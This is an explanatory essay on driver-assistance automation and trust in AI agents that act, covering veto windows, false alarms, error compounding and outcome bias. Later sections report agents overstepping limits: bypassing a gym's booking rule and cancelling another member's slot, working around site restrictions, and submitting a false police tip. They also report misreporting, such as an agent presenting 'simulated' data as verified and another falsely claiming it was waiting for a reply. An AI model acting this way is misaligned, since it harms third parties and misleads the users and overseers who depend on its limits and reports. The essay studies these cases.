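The IIHS has also checked the settings of cars that owners brought to dealerships for service. Its *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reported that 51% of 983 cars had their lane system on. *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reported that 87% of nearly 2,400 cars did in a second survey in 2023. The cars in both surveys kept their last setting when restarted, so if a lane system was off, somebody had probably switched it off.

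Almost all the cars in the second survey could steer as well as warn. Of these, 76% had the steering function on, and another 11% had only the warning on.

The pattern for braking is similar. In *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, the full report of the second survey, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) found automatic emergency braking on in 93% of the 293 cars where they could record a lasting choice. The IIHS reported that 96% had collision warning or braking on, so about 3% had only the warning on. Most newer cars don't let owners turn automatic braking off permanently, so Cox and colleagues could study it in only a small part of their sample.

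These figures show that drivers seldom choose warnings over automatic action when their car offers both. They are weaker evidence about trust, because drivers' settings also depend on how annoying a system is, how hard it is to turn off and whether the owner has ever looked for the switch. A driver may also leave automatic braking on for years without ever feeling it brake.

The design of the switch seems to matter a lot. In the first survey, 86% of Volvo XC90s had their lane-keeping system on, well above the average. Their drivers had to go through several steps in a menu to turn it off, while most other cars had a button. By 2023 a little more than half of the cars used a menu, and Cox and colleagues found that lane-keeping systems in those cars were more likely to be on. Cox described the newer designs as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Part of the rise from 51%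 to 87% may therefore be inertia, as when Claude Code's maker changed the program's default permissions. The two surveys also covered different manufacturers, so the rise doesn't measure how the same owners changed their minds.

The type of alert also affects whether drivers leave a system on. In the first survey, warning systems that vibrated were on in 54% of cars and those that beeped in 46%. The gap was wider for speed warnings. In 2023, the visual warning was on in about 70% of cars, but the audible warning was on in only 14% of the cars that had one. Neither warning controls the car, so this difference in use can't be due to whether a system acts.

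If drivers mainly dislike being nagged, some may mind a small steering correction less than a beep. That would help explain why drivers in both IIHS surveys left lane departure prevention on more often than systems that could only warn. The quality of the correction probably matters too. In track tests reported by Automotive Fleet, a Volvo S90 never crossed the lane line by more than 35 centimetres, while a Honda Accord and a Ford Fusion stayed within that limit in fewer than 20% of trials. The IIHS thinks that steering earlier allows a subtler correction. Cox and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers more often left on the lane systems that intervened earlier and prevented more drifts.

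### Did 45% of drivers turn lane keeping off?

In an Australian survey of 2,007 drivers in June 2025, about 9% had turned lane departure warning or lane keeping off or down. That is 45% of the one in five drivers who had turned something off or down (0.45 × 0.2). The insurer Suncorp published the survey as the 2025 *AAMI Crash Index*. It appears to be the source for *Driver assist technology saves lives* (Haghani, Vij and colleagues, 2025), an article by transport researchers, which reported that nearly 45% of all drivers had turned off lane-keeping assist. That higher figure seems to contradict the dealership figures. The survey also combines lane departure warning with lane keeping, so it can't show whether people objected to the steering or to the beeping.

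The same group had turned off automatic braking slightly more often than collision warning (16% against 11%). That could mean drivers resist systems that act, but the difference is about 20 people, and some cars may have had only one of the two systems.

Among drivers who had turned features off, 69% called them annoying, distracting or too sensitive, 23% said they didn't need them, and only 13% said they didn't trust them. Calling a system too sensitive is partly a complaint about its accuracy, so that reason overlaps with distrust. Still, treating every disabled system as a sign of distrust would misread most of these drivers.

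In Britain, the consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025 and found higher figures. It found that 42% turned off lane-keeping assist at least some of the time, and 34% did so with emergency braking. But 30% also turned off blind-spot monitoring, which only warns, and 32% turned off drowsiness monitoring. The largest share, 46%, turned off speed assist, which in some cars only warns and in others also limits the speed.

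The British and American figures measure different things. Haghani and colleagues explain that lane-keeping assist in most modern cars turns back on the next time the car starts. A British owner who switches it off once to get down a narrow road counts towards the 42% just as much as one who switches it off every morning. In the American survey, researchers looked at each car once and recorded the setting they found.

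Which? reports fear as well as irritation among drivers. Half of those who turned off lane-keeping assist found it dangerous, annoying or distracting, and a 75-year-old woman said she felt the steering wheel "suddenly spin" as her car corrected her while she passed parked vehicles. A warning system could also be wrong in that situation, but without pulling the car towards the parked vehicles.

### Warning, resisting and overriding

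Drivers' trust depends on more than how well a system protects them. Haghani and colleagues cite US data in which automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by 50%, compared with 27% for collision warning alone. If trust depended only on crash prevention, drivers would trust automatic braking more than warnings.

Researchers at the University of Tsukuba have studied how much authority drivers will give a system that can steer or brake. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) calls an intervention soft protection if the driver can override it and hard protection if the driver can't. In *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, Itoh and Inagaki (2012) compared both with a warning. Drivers in a simulator tried to change lanes when another car was in their blind spot. One system sounded an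 alert, another made the steering wheel heavier (soft protection), and a third cancelled the driver's steering to keep the car in its lane (hard protection). Hard protection prevented collisions more effectively than soft protection, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two systems.

Drivers in later experiments at Tsukuba were less enthusiastic about systems that took over the steering. In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh gave each of four groups of ten drivers a different level of help with four dangerous lane changes. There were 27 collisions in 40 attempts without help, 10 when the system made the wheel heavier, and none when it took over the steering. Yet drivers trusted the system that made the wheel heavier slightly more than the one that took over.

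Their caution made more sense in an earlier experiment with 48 drivers, where the systems could not detect some of the dangers. For example, the car ahead might stop suddenly just as a driver aborted a lane change. Drivers then had 39 collisions in 96 attempts with the heavier wheel and 43 with the automatic steering. Taking control away from drivers did not make them safer when the system detected only some of the dangers, and a driver can't easily tell whether the system has missed one.

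Surprise may explain why some drivers accept systems that take over on their own initiative and others don't. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) reports an experiment in which drivers accepted such a system as long as it couldn't surprise them. If surprise is the reason, people should come to trust these systems more as they learn what they do.

Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, followed 42 drivers through four weekly sessions. They drove without the system in the first session and with it in the other three. The system made the steering wheel harder to turn when the driver had some chance of seeing the danger, and took over the steering when another car was in the blind spot. Drivers read a two-page description of the system before the second session, had half an hour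 of illustrated instruction before the third, and had half an hour of practical training before the fourth.

| Session | Crashes in 168 dangerous lane changes | Largest steering angle (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No help | 77 | 0.10 radians |
| 2. Help, after a short description | 26 | 0.18 radians |
| 3. Help, after instruction | 8 | 0.05 radians |
| 4. Help, after practical training | 0 | 0.04 radians |

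Trust was low after the second session, even though crashes had fallen by two thirds. Drivers turned the wheel almost twice as far as they had without help, apparently because they didn't understand what the system was doing and steered against it. This may explain their low trust. Trust rose after the third session and then slipped a little after the fourth, in which there were no crashes.

Drivers in the simulator felt the system pull at the wheel whenever it intervened, but they saw no sign of the collisions they had while driving alone. Muslim and Itoh hid crashes so that a crash wouldn't affect how people drove afterwards. Real drivers similarly notice when their car steers for them, but they can't know for certain that they would have crashed if it hadn't.

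Muslim and Itoh interpret trust as having reached an appropriate level in the last session, partly because drivers' ratings had become more alike. But similar ratings don't show that trust was well calibrated, since the drivers could all have trusted the system too much or all too little. Everyone also did the sessions in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of spending more time with the system.

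### Asking for approval or offering a veto

The overtaking experiment, also run in the Tsukuba simulator, compared advice, approval and a six-second veto window when a self-driving car met a slow queue. All 40 drivers tried each version once, along with a basic version that just followed the queue.

The ratings only weakly support Muslim and colleagues' conclusion that drivers trusted the approval version more than the veto version. Drivers marked their trust on a line from 0 to 10, and the average was above the middle for every version. The veto version scored significantly lower than the advice version (p < 0.01) and the basic version (p < 0.05), but did not differ significantly from the approval version. When drivers rated how much they would like to use each version in the real world, they put the two overtaking versions, approval and veto, below the other two, again with no significant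 difference between approval and veto.

What the drivers did separates the versions more clearly.

| Outcome for the 40 drivers | Advice | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car changed lanes by itself | Not possible | 36 | 25 |
| The driver took over and changed lanes | 37 | 2 | 9 |
| The car stayed behind the queue | 3 | 2 | 6 |

In the veto version, the car changed lanes by itself if the driver did nothing, but 15 of the 40 drivers pressed the button to stop it. Drivers were therefore not simply doing whatever took the least effort, which would have made this version change lanes by itself most often. Nine of those 15 then took the wheel and changed lanes themselves, so they can't have objected to overtaking, but they seem to have objected to the car doing it at a time set by the system.

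Drivers explained that six seconds was too short to decide whether to cancel the manoeuvre while faster cars were passing in the next lane. The approval version also gave them six seconds. But if a driver was still looking over her shoulder when time ran out, the car stayed safely behind the queue in the approval version, whereas it pulled out in the veto version. A veto window therefore leaves the person to bear the consequences of being slow, even when it is as long as the time allowed for approval.

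Drivers did not always check the road before approving a lane change or letting the car make one. Everyone who changed lanes by hand first looked in the right mirror for at least two seconds. In the approval version, 11 drivers pressed the button without looking in it, and in the veto version, six let the car change lanes without having checked. The automated lane changes also left an average gap of about half a second to traffic in the next lane, compared with 1.1 seconds in the basic version, where drivers overtook by hand. Nobody crashed, but both gaps are well below the three seconds that safety guidance recommends. The shorter gaps in automated lane changes may have given some drivers good reason to stop the car and overtake by themselves.

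This behaviour suggests that drivers minded the car deciding to change lanes on its own more than they minded it steering, since 36 let it change lanes when it asked first and only 25 did when it would go ahead unless stopped. Drivers rated the approval version only marginally higher than the veto version, so the ratings don't show this clearly. The study used one quiet simulated motorway with no emergencies, and drivers tried all four versions on the same day, which would have made the differences easy to notice.

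### False alarms and unwarranted interventions

All these systems sometimes react when they shouldn't. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) showed that drivers distinguish between two kinds of mistaken warning. An unnecessary alarm has a cause the driver can see, such as a parked car that edges towards the road and then stops, while a false alarm has no visible cause and seems random.

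In a simulator, 64 people drove for about 27 minutes. They all faced the same 17 events, five of which required them to brake or steer to avoid a collision. A quarter of the drivers had no warning system, and a quarter had one that warned them only of the five real dangers. The rest got 12 additional warnings, so only 29% of their warnings were for a real danger. These additional warnings were unnecessary alarms for half of this group and false alarms for the other half.

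On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 2.5 among drivers who received false alarms and 3.8 among those who received unnecessary ones, although both systems were right equally often. It averaged 3.3 for the system that made no mistakes. Lees and Lee did not report whether 3.8 was significantly higher than 3.3, but unnecessary alarms clearly didn't lower trust the way false ones did. They may have helped drivers see what the system was responding to.

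When a later warning was real, drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often, while those who had received false alarms braked less and were more likely to swerve, probably because they had reacted too late to brake. These effects may differ in size in ordinary driving, because mistaken warnings were far more frequent in the study than on a real road, where one field test recorded about one warning per 100 miles.

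Drivers can ignore a false warning. In Lees and Lee's experiment, drivers braked after only 35% of the false alarms, and on average they slowed by just 0.23 metres per second, less than 1 km/h. But when a car brakes by itself for an obstacle that isn't there, it slows down whatever the driver thinks.

Engineers have to plan for how drivers will react when the car overrules them. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's research description, *Automatic Emergency Brake System*, explains that the car usually gives a warning, then brakes briefly, then brakes fully. The accelerator stops working during full braking, but the driver's body moves forward as the car slows, which can press her foot further down on the pedal, so the car might shoot off when the brakes released. After a series of trials, designers required drivers to move their foot from the accelerator to the brake and back before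 the car would pull away. The university also tests what drivers do when the car brakes for no apparent reason, including whether they jerk the steering wheel, whereas a false beep raises few problems of this kind.

There is little evidence on whether unwarranted interventions reduce trust more than false warnings do. Ratings by the IIHS employees allow a rough comparison. The Infiniti's side-view assist gave false alerts for guardrails and mailboxes, and the employees trusted it about 0.6 points less than the Audi and Honda versions. The Honda's adaptive cruise control changed speed late and harshly, and they trusted it about 0.5 points less than the average for the other three cars. In this small group, bad warnings reduced trust about as much as bad interventions. A proper test would have the car react to the same nonexistent obstacle and vary only whether it beeped or braked.

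A 2019 simulator experiment suggests that false interventions don't keep drivers alert to the possibility that the system will fail. Drivers encountered the automatic braking system nine times before it failed to detect a pedestrian. Those who had seen it miss harmless obstacles were better at avoiding the pedestrian than those who had seen it work perfectly or give false alarms. People seem to learn about the particular kind of mistake they see, so a driver whose car brakes too readily learns to expect unnecessary braking but has no reason to expect the car to miss someone.

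### What carries over to software agents

A driver feels the wheel move when her car steers. She notices every unwanted correction but not the accidents the car prevented, so the system seems worse to her than it is. Someone who sends an AI agent to book a flight may hear nothing until the confirmation arrives, and may never find out that the agent missed a cheaper flight, so the agent seems better than it is. The low rating for active lane keeping is therefore a poor guide to how people will rate an agent that works out of sight.

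Drivers have their hands on the wheel when the system moves it, so much of what they dislike is a struggle over a task they are already doing. A traveller whose agent is using an airline's website isn't competing with it for control of the site. The closest equivalent to the steering system is an agent that edits a document while its user is typing in it, and drivers' complaints about tugging and overcorrection may well apply there.

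Inagaki's analysis of overtrust and overreliance suggests a greater worry, that people may rely too much on agents that act. He argues that people build up an accurate picture of a system if they often see it work, and that they are tempted to rely on it too much if this frees them to do something else. A driver uses adaptive cruise control every day and can relax while it works, so she has both the temptation and the experience to correct it. Emergency braking hardly ever operates, so she has little experience of it, but it lasts only a few seconds and relying on it doesn't free her to do anything else. An agent can save its user an hour while showing her very little of what it did, so she may have the temptation without the experience to correct it.

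The finding about vetoes should carry over better to AI agents, because it depends on what happens when a person doesn't answer in time, not on a physical sensation. A user whose agent will send an email in ten minutes unless she objects is in the same position as the driver whose car is about to pull out. She may stop the email and send it herself an hour later. The agent's designer could easily mistake this for a rejection of the agent's work, when she only wanted time to read the email. The drivers didn't have either option, but a veto window of a day might remove most of the problem for a user who checks her messages, and so might being able to undo the action.

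Lees and Lee's distinction also leads to a prediction about agents that ask before they act. Suppose an agent asks whether it may delete a folder that its user knows is a spare copy. The question is unnecessary, but she can see what prompted it and learns that the agent is careful with deletions. Suppose a second agent asks about one harmless file and then deletes the next ten without asking. She learns nothing about when it will ask. The evidence from drivers suggests that she would trust the first agent more, even if both asked equally many needless questions, and would be more likely to take its next question seriously.

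## What changes when an AI's errors reach the world directly?

A bad recommendation does no damage until somebody follows it, so a person who rejects some of the bad ones prevents some of the losses. A simple model shows how much that is worth. Let p be the share of tasks the AI gets wrong, L the loss when an error takes effect, and d the share of errors the person catches first. The expected loss per task is

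advice: p(1 − d)L

unchecked action: pL

Suppose a travel AI gets 5% of bookings wrong, a wrong booking costs $200, and the traveller catches 40% of the errors when she reviews the AI's advice. If the AI only advises, errors cost her an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6 per trip. If it books without her review, they cost an average of 0.05 × $200 = $10. Her review therefore saves her $4 per trip on average, or pdL, where p is the error rate, d is the share of errors she catches, and L is the loss from each wrong booking.

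But reviewing takes time, and she will sometimes reject a good recommendation. Say she rejects a share r of the good ones, loses M each time because she ends up on a worse flight, and spends time worth c on each review. Letting the AI act is the better choice when

(1 − p)rM + c > pdL

If she rejects 10% of good recommendations and loses $50 each time, she loses an average of $4.75 per recommendation. That is more than the review saves, so she would do better to let the AI book. If she never rejects a good one but values her time at $30 an hour, a review longer than eight minutes costs more than it saves. With an AI that gets only 1% of bookings wrong, the limit is about a minute and a half. Reviewing every action is therefore hard to justify for an accurate agent unless the possible loss is large.

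Which errors she catches also matters. Suppose that of the five errors in every hundred trips, four cost $50 each and one costs $800, so the average is still $200. If she catches two of the five, or 40%, her remaining loss is $1.50 a trip if one of them is the $800 error and $9 a trip if both are $50 errors.

Catching an agent's errors after it acts still helps the user if she can undo them. If the traveller spots the same 40% of errors in her confirmation emails and pays $50 to change each ticket, letting the agent act costs her $7 a trip. Advice therefore loses much of its advantage over action when actions are cheap to reverse and the user reads what the agent sends her.

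### How errors accumulate over a long task

Booking a trip can take an agent dozens of steps, and it can make an error at any of them. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. It falls below half at 69 steps. A user who has seen the agent succeed at about 90% of ten-step tasks will trust it too much if she expects the same success rate on longer ones.

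Small improvements in an agent's accuracy per step can greatly increase the number of steps it can complete without an error. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it can take about 690 steps before its chance of having made no errors falls to half. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this kind of compounding to argue that tests on short tasks can make AI progress look slower than it is.

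Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the idea to time. It measures a task's length by how long a human would need to do it. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of that time, doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data can't establish this. If half of all tasks carry a 20% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry 1%, about 10.5% of runs fail at the first step. By the tenth step, most runs of the riskier tasks have failed, so only about 3.4% of the remaining runs fail at that step, even though each task's risk per step hasn't changed.

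Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao applied this method to public data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found no model whose risk clearly fell. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested that the risk was neither constant nor falling, but in the newer release they depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long the tasks take humans. A user therefore has no good reason to watch an agent less closely because it has worked for an hour without failing.

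*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs with ten models. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then levelled off. For most models, success at first fell faster than the formula predicts. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in an error once they have made it, but that can't fully explain the faster drop, because the formula already counts a run as lost after one error. First errors must also have become more common in longer tasks, or repairs must have become rarer. One possible cause is an effect described in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, which found that models made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their earlier mistakes. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect.

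### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Many errors are not fatal. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports errors in 36.9% of successful runs. If an agent repairs some of its errors before they do harm, only the rest count towards failure. The table assumes one error in every hundred steps.

| Share of errors the agent repairs | No lasting error in 10 steps | In 50 steps | In 200 steps |
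|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| Half | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 80% | 98% | 90% | 67% |

A more accurate model isn't necessarily better at correcting its own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built for long tasks, cites a comparison of older models in which one with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8% of its errors and one with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. The more accurate model would still finish with far fewer errors, and its errors were probably harder to spot.

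*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents fail to correct errors by having a language model annotate 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering questions. The error that led to failure typically entered in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent noted that its distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it had found as verified.

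An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief. This is little evidence of how often agents repair their errors, because the researchers studied only failures and traced each one to an error that had survived. If an agent had fully repaired its only serious error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

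An error is even harder to repair once it has changed something outside the agent's own records. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would let it try again, but the account would keep the wrong name. Restoring an agent can also do new damage. Wang and colleagues cite work in which restored agents repeated completed actions, including payments.

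### What users report

In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that operate websites and programs through their graphical interfaces, clicking and typing as a person would. They analysed 221 Reddit posts about things that had gone wrong or might go wrong, and interviewed 14 users.

The study found failures at every stage of a task. One agent misread a request for a spreadsheet and produced a survey. Another selected flights on the 18th and 27th when asked for the 19th and 26th. A third ordered two items without telling its user, and a fourth accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. Agents also often failed to notice that they were stuck and, for example, kept opening and closing the same settings menu.

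An adviser could also have suggested the wrong dates, but it could not have stopped the recording. The comparison of $6 with $10 used the same error rate for both systems, but an agent that acts can make mistakes in carrying out a decision as well as in making it. It also prevents some of the user's mistakes, such as typing the wrong date on the payment page, so its overall error rate could be higher or lower than an adviser's.

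Users protected themselves by running agents on isolated systems, confining them to one folder and watching them work. These precautions take time, and the agents were already slow. One user reported that an agent took over two hours on a task that would have taken the user three minutes.

The study can't show how common these failures were, because the researchers searched for words such as "mistake" and "fault", and some posts described fears rather than actual failures, such as the fear that an agent would delete every file on a computer. The agents in the study were also early ones.

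### Wrong results and unauthorised actions

The double order could have had two causes, though the same parcel would arrive either way. The agent may have entered the wrong quantity, a mistake of competence that gives its user reason to doubt its accuracy. Or it may have decided that she would like a spare and spent her money without permission, which gives her reason to doubt that it will respect limits. In the second case, she could feel delegation regret even if she is glad to have the spare.

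An agent can overstep in ways that don't show up in the result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through 18 scripted actions, seven of which went beyond the day's goals. In one, the agent phoned the airport without being asked. In another, it read the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. A user who saw only the finished budget might think it excellent and never learn that the agent had used their bank activity to prepare it.

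An overstep that benefits the user may harm other people. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the security firm Aikido re-created an incident, widely noticed in August 2026, in which an agent booked a gym class. In nine of ten test runs, the agent bypassed the gym's limit on when members could book. In two, it also cancelled another fictional member's reservation. Someone who cared only about getting into the class would call these runs successes. The booking model leaves out this harm if L includes only the user's losses.

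Anthropic disclosed similar behaviour on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). For example, its Claude models had submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

In July 2026, a model assigned to try out activities on randomly chosen webpages submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to police in Philadelphia. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The harm was small because the tip was marked as spam, not because anyone supervising the model stopped it.

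The tip was false, but the model should not have sent any tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which describes Anthropic's report, the model's instructions ruled out logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms. A list of forbidden actions protects people only against the actions its writer thought of. A person given the same list would probably have understood that it did not permit a false report to the police.

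Anthropic called most of the behaviour it disclosed "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. This complicates the case for agents that recover from mistakes. Trying another route is useful when a page fails to load but can be overstepping when the page requires a fee. Agents that are better at overcoming obstacles will complete more tasks, but they may also break more rules unless they can tell a malfunction from a restriction.

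### Can an agent regain trust?

Research on trust between people similarly distinguishes competence violations, which come from inability or error, from integrity violations, which come from dishonesty or moral failure. According to the review in *Denial and Empathy*, trust falls further after an integrity violation. Apologies work better after competence violations, while denying involvement works better after accusations about integrity. But an agent can't credibly deny making the purchase if its trace shows that it did.

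In two experiments reported in *Is Trust for Sale?*, financial compensation restored trust after a competence violation but not after an integrity violation. After a competence violation, paying more than the loss worked no better than paying the exact amount. If this carries over to agents, a refund should help restore a traveller's trust in an agent that booked the wrong Thursday, but do much less if the agent bought a ticket she hadn't approved.

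Whether users forgive an agent for overstepping depends on why they think it did so. A user who thinks the agent misread its permissions may forgive the error as she would forgive a chatbot for giving a wrong date. If she thinks the agent knew the limit and ignored it, she will probably react as she would to a dishonest person. But *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* notes that a failure of competence can make people doubt integrity as well.

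*Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) proposes comparing a robot's poor performance with a moral violation of equal magnitude. An experiment with booking agents could do the same by having one agent lose $200 by booking the wrong date and another spend $200 without permission. If the amounts differed, people might trust the second agent less simply because it cost them more.

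The closest evidence on agents comes from the experiment by Oh and colleagues. When an agent stopped asking permission and then started asking again, trust in it recovered only partly. But participants read the whole history in one sitting, and months of good behaviour might restore more trust.

Research reviewed in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) found that no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust in robots after repeated violations, but showing that the system had actually improved could raise trust above its starting level. Trust also drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise, according to studies cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026). An agent that says it will always ask before spending money should therefore have a block on unapproved payments.

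Explanations may help more when an agent gives them as it acts. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot departed from a person's instruction, and trust recovered more when the robot explained itself as it did so. For an agent that runs into a restriction, stopping to explain may be safer still, since *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) cites a finding that failures to act harm trust less than wrong actions do.

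When an agent that can act makes a mistake, its user can restrict what it is allowed to do rather than wait for an apology. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions that can also act, describes one user who lost patience with repairs after repeated faults. Another found that her agent had modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. She kept the agent but made its permissions read-only, so it could still tell her what was in her files but not change them.

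## How well can people judge an agent by its results alone?

If an agent books a trip that goes well, the traveller will probably conclude that the agent chose well. She may be wrong, because a careless choice can turn out well by luck. Outcome bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome depended on chance.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed in five experiments that people tend to rate the same decision higher when it turns out well. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all such pairs of cases, ratings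 averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect the ratings. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

Each student had rated both versions of a case, which might have suggested to them that the outcome mattered. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one version, and the bias appeared again.

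Baron and Hershey's last experiment comes closest to delegation. They asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the next card was red. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" with unknown proportions. The classmate tried one deck and then the other, and either won both times or lost both times. The students then said whether they would let the classmate make two more choices for them, and at what price.

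When the classmate had started with the mystery deck and won, 13 of 29 students became more willing to hand over the choice and one became less willing. When the classmate had lost, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the losing classmate had made the better decisions. Both classmates switched decks, but the loser did so after drawing a black card from the mystery deck, which is a reason to switch, and the winner did so after drawing a red card, which is a reason to stay.

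### Judging a decision nobody saw

Baron and Hershey's participants knew everything the decision maker had known, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from its outcome. The user of an agent that acts rarely knows everything the agent knew. If she doesn't know which flights it considered, a bad trip is some evidence of a bad choice. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be fair evidence in such cases, but suspect that people still give them too much weight.

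The traveller could judge an advisory system more easily. She would have seen the 9:40 among the options it listed before the trip, and might remember thinking that the connection in Frankfurt was tight. With an agent, she may not think about the connection until she has made or missed it, in which case she has no earlier judgement of her own to compare with the outcome.

*Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* describes an investment experiment in which some participants received advice before deciding and others did not. Chance then determined their payoff. The results suggest that advice can eliminate outcome bias, especially after bad outcomes, if it removes doubt about the quality of the decision. But participants who received advice also had stronger emotional reactions to bad outcomes. A traveller who knew that her agent had chosen well might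 therefore judge it fairly after a missed connection and still be upset.

### Experiments with AI

*Ain’t blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) reports an experiment in which one person delegated a risky financial decision to another, who could make it personally or use an algorithm. The first person then rewarded or penalised the second, either before or after learning how the investment had done. Outcomes strongly affected the rewards and penalties, whether the person or the algorithm had made the decision. But these went to the person in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show how people judge the algorithm itself.

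*How Humans Judge Machines*, a 2021 book, compared Americans' reactions to scenarios in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. It concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), this conclusion rests on more than 80 randomised experiments. In the underlying model, as described in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, judgements of machines depended almost entirely on how much harm they did, while judgements of people depended on the harm multiplied by how intentional it seemed. People therefore judged machines more harshly for accidents.

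Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found instead that blame depended far more on whether an agent knew about a harmful side effect than on whether anyone was harmed. Their 513 participants read about an employee, a company or a robot using a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. In some versions a dry season followed and many people fell ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the pollution and nobody did. Knowledge mattered more than the outcome for all three agents. Participants blamed the robot slightly less when people fell ill, but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.047) when the robot knew about the side effect and not significant when it didn't, so it is weak evidence for a reversed bias. The study does count against the claim that people judge machines by outcomes alone.

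People may also give an AI more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. On a 200-point scale, people rated the AI 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided a crash than when the driver crashed. The driver's rating differed by only about three points. However, the crash and no-crash versions were separate stages with different participants, and the AI only gave advice.

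Rewards, blame and responsibility are different from trust. To test trust directly, researchers could adapt the card experiment to a booking agent. Every participant would see the agent choose the same non-refundable fare for the same good reasons. Half would then learn that the meeting went ahead, and half that the client cancelled it. If the first group were more willing to let the agent book the next trip, outcome bias would be the likely reason.

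### What a run of successes shows

Even someone with no outcome bias can learn little from a short record. If an agent fails on a share p of its tasks and the failures are independent, its chance of completing n tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with the steps of a long task. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

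After 20 successes in a row, the 95% upper limit on an agent's failure rate is 13.9%. An agent with that failure rate would still complete 20 tasks in a row about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, the user needs 299 successes in a row.

The 13.9% limit is cautious, and the agent's real failure rate is probably lower. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, then after 20 successes the chance of failure on the next task is 1 in 22, or 4.5%. That may be good enough for restaurant bookings, but someone whose agent pays salaries should give more weight to the limit.

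These figures assume that the user sees every failure. If she sees only a share v of them, the limit becomes (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/v.

| Tasks with no visible failure | All failures visible | Half visible | One in ten visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% | No limit |
| 20 | 14% | 28% | No limit |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% | 10% |

"No limit" means the record can't rule out any failure rate. If only one failure in ten is visible, an agent that failed at every task would still have about a 12% chance of getting through 20 tasks without a visible failure. Thorough checks help because they reveal more failures. If a quick look reveals half of all failures, 20 thorough checks provide about as much evidence as 40 quick looks.

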